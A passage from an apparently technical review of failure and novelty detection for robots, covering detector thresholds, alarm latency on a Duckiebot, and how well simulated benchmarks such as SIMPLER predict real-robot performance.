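In trials on a real four-legged robot, with 20 runs per kind of event, InFeR detected 90% to 100% of the events. Recovery was less reliable. One version detected all 20 obstructions it could have escaped with a few local movements, but it got out of only 15. When a person appeared close by, it detected 18 of 20 cases and recovered in 17. A variant that chose its movements at random, without the heat map, also detected 18 but recovered in only 11. Every run contained an event, so these trials don't measure how often the robot would stop unnecessarily on a normal walk.

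### False-alarm limits under a shift

InFeR, FAIL-Detect and SAFE all set their thresholds with conformal prediction. Each method averages the scores from a set of normal or successful runs to get $\mu_t$ at each time $t$. It then adds a margin $h_t$ wide enough that a new run of the same kind should stay below $\mu_t + h_t$ throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 5%, no more than about 5% of such runs should cause a false alarm.

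The limit on false alarms assumes that the new run has the same conditions as the recorded ones. A green towel breaks this assumption, so the robot may fold it correctly while the score stays above the threshold. The limit can therefore fail in the cases where engineers want to rely on it.

Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version that doesn't need the assumption. If the monitor's safety margin is too small, the program widens it for later steps. Over long periods, this keeps the share of steps with too small a margin near a target of 10%. For a run of 200 steps, however, their settings guarantee only that this share is at most about a fifth.

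*SAFE* directly tests how well alarms predict failure on new tasks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent (guessing gives 50), averaged over the combinations of VLA model and simulator to which all the listed scores apply.

| Score | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE, simplest network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82.3 | 77.0 |
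| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| The main FAIL-Detect score | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |

The methods score similarly on the training tasks and differ clearly only on new ones. In one simulator, the Mahalanobis score fell from 88.4 on training tasks to 52.8 on new tasks, barely better than guessing. SAFE isn't always the best, though. With π0 on LIBERO's long tasks, sampling ten possible actions and measuring how much they vary scored 75.2 on new tasks, against 73.3 for the better SAFE network.

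The LIBERO tasks were also new only to the detector, because the VLA models had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO. The results show that a failure detector can work on tasks it wasn't trained on, but not how well it works when the task is also new to the robot.

### Forty emergency stops

Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested whether alarms came in time, using a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that drives in a model town called Duckietown. They placed an obstacle in its lane, 70 cm ahead, and let the robot drive. The motors were supposed to stop if the detector's score for an image passed the threshold. They made ten runs with each of four obstacles.

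The robot stopped in 35 of the 40 runs (87.5%) and hit the obstacle in the other five. In every run, including those five, at least one camera image scored above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, so the detection rate per run was 100%.

The difference comes from computing time. The camera took 30 images a second, but the detector needed about 0.54 seconds for a typical image on the robot's small computer (the paper prints "542sec", evidently meaning milliseconds). It skipped the images that arrived in the meantime and ran only 288 times in the 40 runs. Sending images to the detector and stop commands to the motors took little time by comparison.

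In the worst case, a telling image arrives just after the detector has started on an earlier one. The robot then drives on while the detector finishes the old image and processes the new one. At speed $v$, with processing times $t_1$ and $t_2$ and a braking distance $b$, it travels

$$d = v\,(t_1 + t_2) + b.$$

Suppose the robot drives at 0.3 m/s, an invented speed, and stops almost at once, so $b$ is close to zero. The second row uses the last two processing times before a collision, taken from the collision where those times were longest.

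| | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical images | 0.54 s | 0.54 s | 33 cm |
| Before one collision | 1.20 s | 1.33 s | 76 cm |

With typical times, the robot would stop safely if the first informative image came 40 cm from the obstacle. With the slow times, it would hit the obstacle even if that image came at the start, 70 cm away.

When Yuhas and colleagues recalculated the runs, they found that a lower threshold would make the robot stop earlier. It would also cause more stops while the obstacle was still far away. Their threshold was already low, at the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images, so one in five of those images would trigger a stop. At 0.54 seconds per image, a robot on a clear track could expect a false alarm about every 2.7 seconds. The 40 runs don't measure that rate because all of them had an obstacle in the lane. The program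 that steered the robot only followed the lane markings, so the robot would hit any obstacle it didn't stop for. The runs therefore never included unfamiliar input that the robot could handle.

In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) ran a later demonstration on a faster computer with an operating system modified to meet deadlines. They dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow. The detector always responded within 0.8 seconds and stopped the robot, and on a clear track the robot reached the end without a false alarm. In the earlier study, the detector typically took less than 0.8 seconds, but before four of the five collisions it took longer than that on at least one of its last two images. However, the detector in the demonstration shared the computer with a network that looks for rubber ducks, and that network became much slower when all the programs ran together. If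 a robot used such a network to avoid obstacles, adding the detector could make the robot less safe.

### The case for novelty alarms

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that a failure detector must be trained on failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues argue that robot arms fail in too many ways to list, and that a detector trained on some of them may miss others. Even when putting a square piece on a peg, a simple task, their robot dropped the piece early or late, left it tilted in various ways or didn't pick it up at all. Collecting failures also takes time. They cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 recorded attempts, roughly two hours of robot time, to train its failure classifier. Researchers also can't deliberately cause crashes between real cars to collect training data.

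An ordinary novelty detector can also raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong, because it can respond to the first strange image. The method by Farid and colleagues needs bad results before it can detect a shift.

Whether such an alarm is worth acting on depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a stop costs $c$, a failure costs $L$, and a fraction $q$ of alarms come before a failure that stopping would prevent. Stopping pays off on average if

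$$q > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a needless stop delays a delivery robot by one minute and a collision takes ten hours to repair, stopping is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 600 precedes a collision. A very imprecise detector could meet that standard. On a motorway, a sudden stop can itself cause a crash, so $c$ is far higher and the same detector might do more harm than good. Saving the image for later training takes almost no effort, and a novelty alarm is useful for that purpose even if the robot would have succeeded.

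The argument that failures are too rare to learn from is weaker for robot arms than for cars. According to *SAFE*, most leading VLA models succeed in only 30% to 60% of attempts when a real robot gets an unfamiliar instruction. A laboratory therefore collects plenty of failures in ordinary testing, and the SAFE detector needs only one label per run, success or failure.

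## How can one check that a test resembles real change?

An alarm that predicts failure on a benchmark will help on a real road or factory floor only if the benchmark's changes resemble those that occur there. Judging this requires separating a change's size, realism and relevance to the task. Size is the distance between the original and changed inputs under a chosen measure. Realism depends on whether a real sensor could record such a scene and how likely the scene is to occur. A change is relevant if it alters the correct action or makes the system more likely to fail.

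These invented examples for a self-driving car show that the three can vary separately:

| Change | Size in the image | Realistic? | Relevant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise replaces every pixel | Very large | No | Yes |
| A sofa appears halfway up a building | Medium | No | No |
| Snow covers the fields beside a cleared road | Large | Yes | Hardly |
| A stopped school bus extends its stop arm | Small | Yes | Yes |

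### A large change around a USB slot

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a motherboard slot. For each proposed movement, a network called a safety critic predicts the risk of a safety violation, such as excessive force, and estimates how well its training data supports that prediction. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, another controller moves the arm to a safer position.

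To test the critic under unfamiliar conditions, Shithil and Liu added new objects, rearranged the cables and changed the visual layout around the slot. They computed the Mahalanobis distance in the critic's features. Familiar runs had an average distance of about 1.2, while the changed runs had distances above 8.5.

These distances show that the critic's features changed substantially, which is all Shithil and Liu claim. The distances don't show that the change was realistic, because random noise or a hand over the lens could also produce a large distance. The test uses real cables and objects on a real robot, but one would have to look at actual workbenches to find out whether their cable layouts are similar.

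The distance is also a poor guide to how much the change mattered. It rose about sevenfold, but the critic's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe runs, fell only from 84% to 74%. The critic caught 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%, but correctly passed 91% of safe runs, up from 86%. Shithil and Liu tested the changed conditions separately from the arm's training on the task, so the results don't show whether the arm failed more often among the new cables.

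Distances from different papers are not comparable either. If inputs have the same mean and covariance as the reference data, their average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of features. The hidden layers of Shithil and Liu's critic have 256 units, so their printed formula should give familiar runs a distance of about 16, the square root of 256. They probably rescaled the distance or used fewer features.

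### Can a classifier tell the two sets apart?

A distance compares changed inputs with familiar ones. To judge realism, one has to compare synthetic inputs with real examples of the same change. Suppose a benchmark contains rendered images of crates on a road, and a tester has photographs of real crates on similar roads. A classifier can test whether the two sets differ:

1. Take equal numbers of photographs and rendered images, and label each image "real" or "rendered".
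2. Split the images into a training half and a test half. Keep all frames from one scene in the same half, or the classifier can succeed by memorising scenes.
3. Train the classifier on the training half to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test half.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the result of guessing.

If the two sets came from the same distribution, the accuracy on $n$ independent test images would have a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 400 images this is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 58% would be 3.2 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing and very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 400 images are frames from only 20 scenes, the evidence is much weaker.

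An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the sets match, because the classifier may be too simple or have too few training images. A high accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the classifier can use any difference between the sets. Even if the crates look realistic, it may detect a repeating pattern in the rendered asphalt, missing camera noise or sharp edges like those of pasted objects.

The tester can narrow down the cause by repeating the test without crates and then with only the crates. These results are invented:

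| Images compared | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Real and rendered roads with crates | 97% |
| Real and rendered empty roads | 96% |
| Real and rendered crates, with everything else masked | 61% |

In this case, the rendering of the road alone can explain nearly all of the first result, so improving the crates would hardly lower that result.

The classifier test can't show whether the difference affects the system under test. A driving network may be unaffected by the asphalt pattern that the classifier used, or it may depend heavily on a difference that people can barely see.

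### Running the same systems in both versions

A tester can check whether a synthetic test resembles real change by running several systems in real scenes and in synthetic copies of them, then comparing the systems' failure rates and ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this for robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of common laboratory setups, to test policies trained on real robot data.

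They compare the results with two measures. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of system $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one. The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 if the pairs $(R_i, S_i)$ lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking errors are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

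The last factor is 1 if the simulation ranks two systems in the opposite order from their real-world results, and 0 otherwise. Getting the order wrong therefore adds little when their real success rates differ by 2 percentage points, but a lot when one system is good and the other is bad.

Comparing average scores is not enough, as an invented example shows. Three delivery robots drive past boxes in a real corridor and in two simulators. Robot A relies on its camera and makes mistakes in simulator 1 because the graphics are crude. Robot C relies on lidar, and simulator 1 produces unrealistically clean lidar data.

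| | Real corridor | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Robot B | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Robot C | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Pearson $r$ | – | −1 | 1 |
| MMRV | – | 0.33 | 0 |

Simulator 1 gets the average exactly right but ranks the worst robot first. Simulator 2 underestimates every robot's score by 30 points but ranks the robots correctly. A company could use Simulator 2 to choose a robot, but not to estimate how often that robot will hit a box.

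### SIMPLER and its successors

Li, Hsu and colleagues placed simulated objects and arms in front of photographs of the real backgrounds, matched the surface colours to the real ones, and adjusted the simulated motors until the arm moved like the real one. With six policies on one robot, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Three of the six were versions of one model at different stages of training, including one from the beginning, so the policies differed widely in skill, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

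Rendering flaws alone could change the results substantially. The Octo-Base policy never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original surface colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one adjusted version. Partial improvements didn't always help. In a test with three policies that opened and closed drawers, MMRV improved from 0.087 without any visual matching to 0.050 when the background, drawer and arm all matched reality, but worsened to 0.142 when only the background and drawer matched. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of a scene confuse the policies.

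They also compared the effects of particular changes. New plain table colours lowered the success rate by an average of 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while new patterns lowered it by 25% and 24%. Octo-Base was so sensitive to the colour of the simulated arm that they predicted it would also do badly if the real arm looked different. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X.

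SIMPLER predicts real-robot performance less well for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent VLA models on nine tasks, using real robots and three simulators. The tests included changes in vision (such as blur and lighting), instruction, layout and the kind of object handled. The average correlation between SIMPLER's scores and the real-robot scores was only 0.402.

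The study also checks whether each kind of change harms models as much in simulation as in reality. For each model, the most harmful kind of change scores 1, the least harmful scores 0, and the others fall in between. The table shows these scores averaged over the models, along with the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

| | Real robots | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
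| Vision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| New object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | – |
| Spearman correlation with real ranking | – | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

On the real robots, new objects did the most harm to all five models, since their average is 1.00, the maximum, which is possible only if every model has that value. In VLA-Arena, they appear fairly mild, and SIMPLER doesn't test them. REALM comes closest to the real pattern. These values measure only relative harm, so 1.00 could mean a small loss in one simulator and a large one in another.

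The rankings are less certain than the table suggests. The study ran each model on the real robots five times for each combination of task and kind of change, or about 45 times per kind of change. With that many runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so models with similar scores could easily swap places. Five models in random order would also reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, although an average of 0.7 over four kinds of change is less likely to occur by chance. The study says its results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

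SIMPLER's decline may be partly due to its fixed background photographs. According to *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this method can't handle a moving camera, and most recent policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. PolaRiS reconstructs a scene in 3D from a two-to-five-minute video. After a little extra training on simulated data, the policies' simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with their real ones.

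*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, describes a way to test robot policies in generated video. An image editor adds something to a photograph of the robot's table, and a video model then predicts what the robot's cameras would record as the robot moves. The team checked these predictions by physically rebuilding the edited scenes. For the team's best policy, the video model correctly predicted that soft toys lying nearby would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth more, and a new object to handle most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although the predicted rates were too low.

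In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), by contrast, all five policies did better in simulation than on the real robot, but they ranked in the same order in both. A developer could use either system to choose a policy, but would need to correct its results before using them to estimate the policy's failure rate.

Some simulated benchmarks are checked less thoroughly. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulation with reality on one task, using three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulator could rank policies of similar skill.

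CARLA benchmarks are harder to check in this way. One could put real hay bales on a closed track to copy the blocked roads in Fail2Drive, but most of the tested models were trained on CARLA's images and might fail only because real images look different. PlanT 2.0 would be a better candidate because it receives the positions of objects instead of images.

### Real tools and 3D-printed ones

A test that uses physical objects has no rendering flaws. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) used a camera on a robot arm to photograph ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects. A program cut each object out of its image, and eight vision-language models described the object in a few words. Tavella and colleagues then compared these descriptions with captions written by people.

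All eight models' descriptions of the printed objects scored lower on CIDEr, a metric that gives more weight to distinctive words. Qwen 2.5 VL's score fell from 1.43 to 0.60, and BLIP-2's from 0.94 to 0.13. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another described a bolt as a firearm.

Most of the printed objects are not copies of the real tools, although Tavella and colleagues present them as geometrically similar counterparts. Only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench appear in both sets. The real set also has pliers, tweezers and a multimeter, while six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts. Part of the drop may therefore come from the different kinds of object in each set. With ten objects per set, Qwen's drop is only about 1.3 times its standard error, although BLIP-2's is about three times.

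The choice of score also affects the conclusion. ROUGE, which counts shared words, rose for four of the eight models, probably because every reference caption for a printed object contains "plastic" and a colour. A model can match those two words without recognising the object. CLIPScore, which compares the description directly with the image, barely changed.

A better-controlled version would use 3D-printed copies of the same ten tools, photographed in the same positions, with some painted in the original colours. This would separate the effects of colour and material. It still wouldn't test conditions that most robots are likely to meet, because few workshops use plastic versions of these tools.

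### How the test set changes a detector's score

The choice of test set can matter as much as the choice of detection method. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates visual similarity from similarity of meaning, which roughly matches the distinction between covariate and semantic shift.

They trained a generative network to make images that resemble the training data but belong to none of its classes. Many of these images show patches of familiar things in the wrong order. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in per cent, for some of their detectors on four existing sets of unfamiliar images and on the generated set. ViT-B/16, ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers, and the ensemble averages five such classifiers.

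| Detector | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Texture | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, maximum softmax | 82.1 | 59.8 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 75.7 |
| ViT-L/32, maximum softmax | 86.9 | 56.6 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ensemble | 95.1 | 75.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax | 52.8 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 53.4 |

The same ViT-B/16 detector performs well on OpenImage-O but only slightly better than guessing on Species. The ensemble always ranks first here and ResNet-50 always last, and Mukhoti and colleagues emphasise that the ranking is broadly the same on all the sets. But detectors with closer scores can change order. ViT-L/32 scores more than four points higher than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-O and the generated images, but two or three points lower on Species and OpenImage-O.

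Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images needn't show real objects to be useful for testing. This seriously challenges the demand for realism, since strange images that rank detectors correctly can serve as a benchmark. However, they compare their images with other benchmarks, which they explicitly assume reflect real-world performance. If all the sets share a flaw, their agreement doesn't reveal it. The study also covers whole-image classification, so its result may not hold for finding a small crate on a road.

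Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that more than half of the images in some widely used sets of unfamiliar images contain objects from the training classes. A detector loses points for correctly treating these objects as familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement set, NINCO, and checked every image for familiar objects. Chan and colleagues removed the bicycles from Lost and Found for the same reason.

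### Unseen at which stage of training?

Even after such a check, part of the system may have seen the object in training. Many robots and detectors now use a network trained first on huge collections of images and text, then on a much smaller set for the task. In papers, "unseen" often means only that the object was missing from the smaller set.

In the tests with generated video, for example, the Gemini Robotics Team used objects including a blue teacup, a pink kitchen brush and a toy elephant, which it states were unseen during policy training. But the policies started from a vision-language model, which has almost certainly learned from pictures of teacups and brushes. The results therefore show how well the robot can apply general knowledge to an object it has never handled. They are weaker evidence of how it would cope with something that had never appeared in any picture, such as a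 prototype machine part.

General knowledge of an object doesn't guarantee the right action. In one generated run, the instruction was to put the brush in a bowl, but the arm moved towards a more familiar banana.

A test can still be fair if the system saw similar objects in pre-training. The robot will have the same general knowledge when it encounters a teacup in a kitchen, so its score can be a good guide to how it will perform there. Earlier exposure is more of a problem when a tester compares a pre-trained system with one trained only on driving data, because a difference in scores could come from the quality of the method or the breadth of the training data.

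The test images themselves may also have been part of the earlier training. RoadAnomaly21 consists of photographs from the web, and a network trained on web images may have learned from some of them. Hiding the benchmark's labels doesn't prevent this, since such networks can learn from images without them. A tester can search the training data if its owner publishes it, or use pictures taken after the data was collected, as Fishyscapes Web did with its regular updates. A tester can also 3D-print a shape that has never existed before.

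### What a benchmark should report

A reader can't assess any of this from an average score. The following details would help:

| Detail | What it lets a reader check |
| --- | --- |
| The size of each change, with its unit and, for feature distances, the layer and scaling | Whether two benchmarks test changes of similar size |
| The source of each object and the way it got into the scene | Whether a detector could respond to traces of the construction method |
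| The correct action before and after the change, with the measured free space for obstacles | Whether ignoring the change would be enough to pass |
| Separate results for alarms and for behaviour, including on harmless changes | Whether alarms coincide with failures or only with novelty |
| Every stage of each system's training and the data used, as far as known | What "unseen" means |
| Results for each system and each kind of change | Whether an average hides a reversed ranking |
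| Any matched real trials, including who scored them and by what rules | How well the synthetic results predict real ones |
| The number of independent scenes and runs, with confidence intervals | Whether a difference could be due to chance |

*SO-101 Bench* shows why confidence intervals matter. It used the same 45 layouts, success criteria and time limits in simulation and on the real robot. The MMRV was 0.000, a perfect score, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.169. At the upper end, the simulator would rank policies in the wrong order even when their real success rates differ by about 17 percentage points on average.
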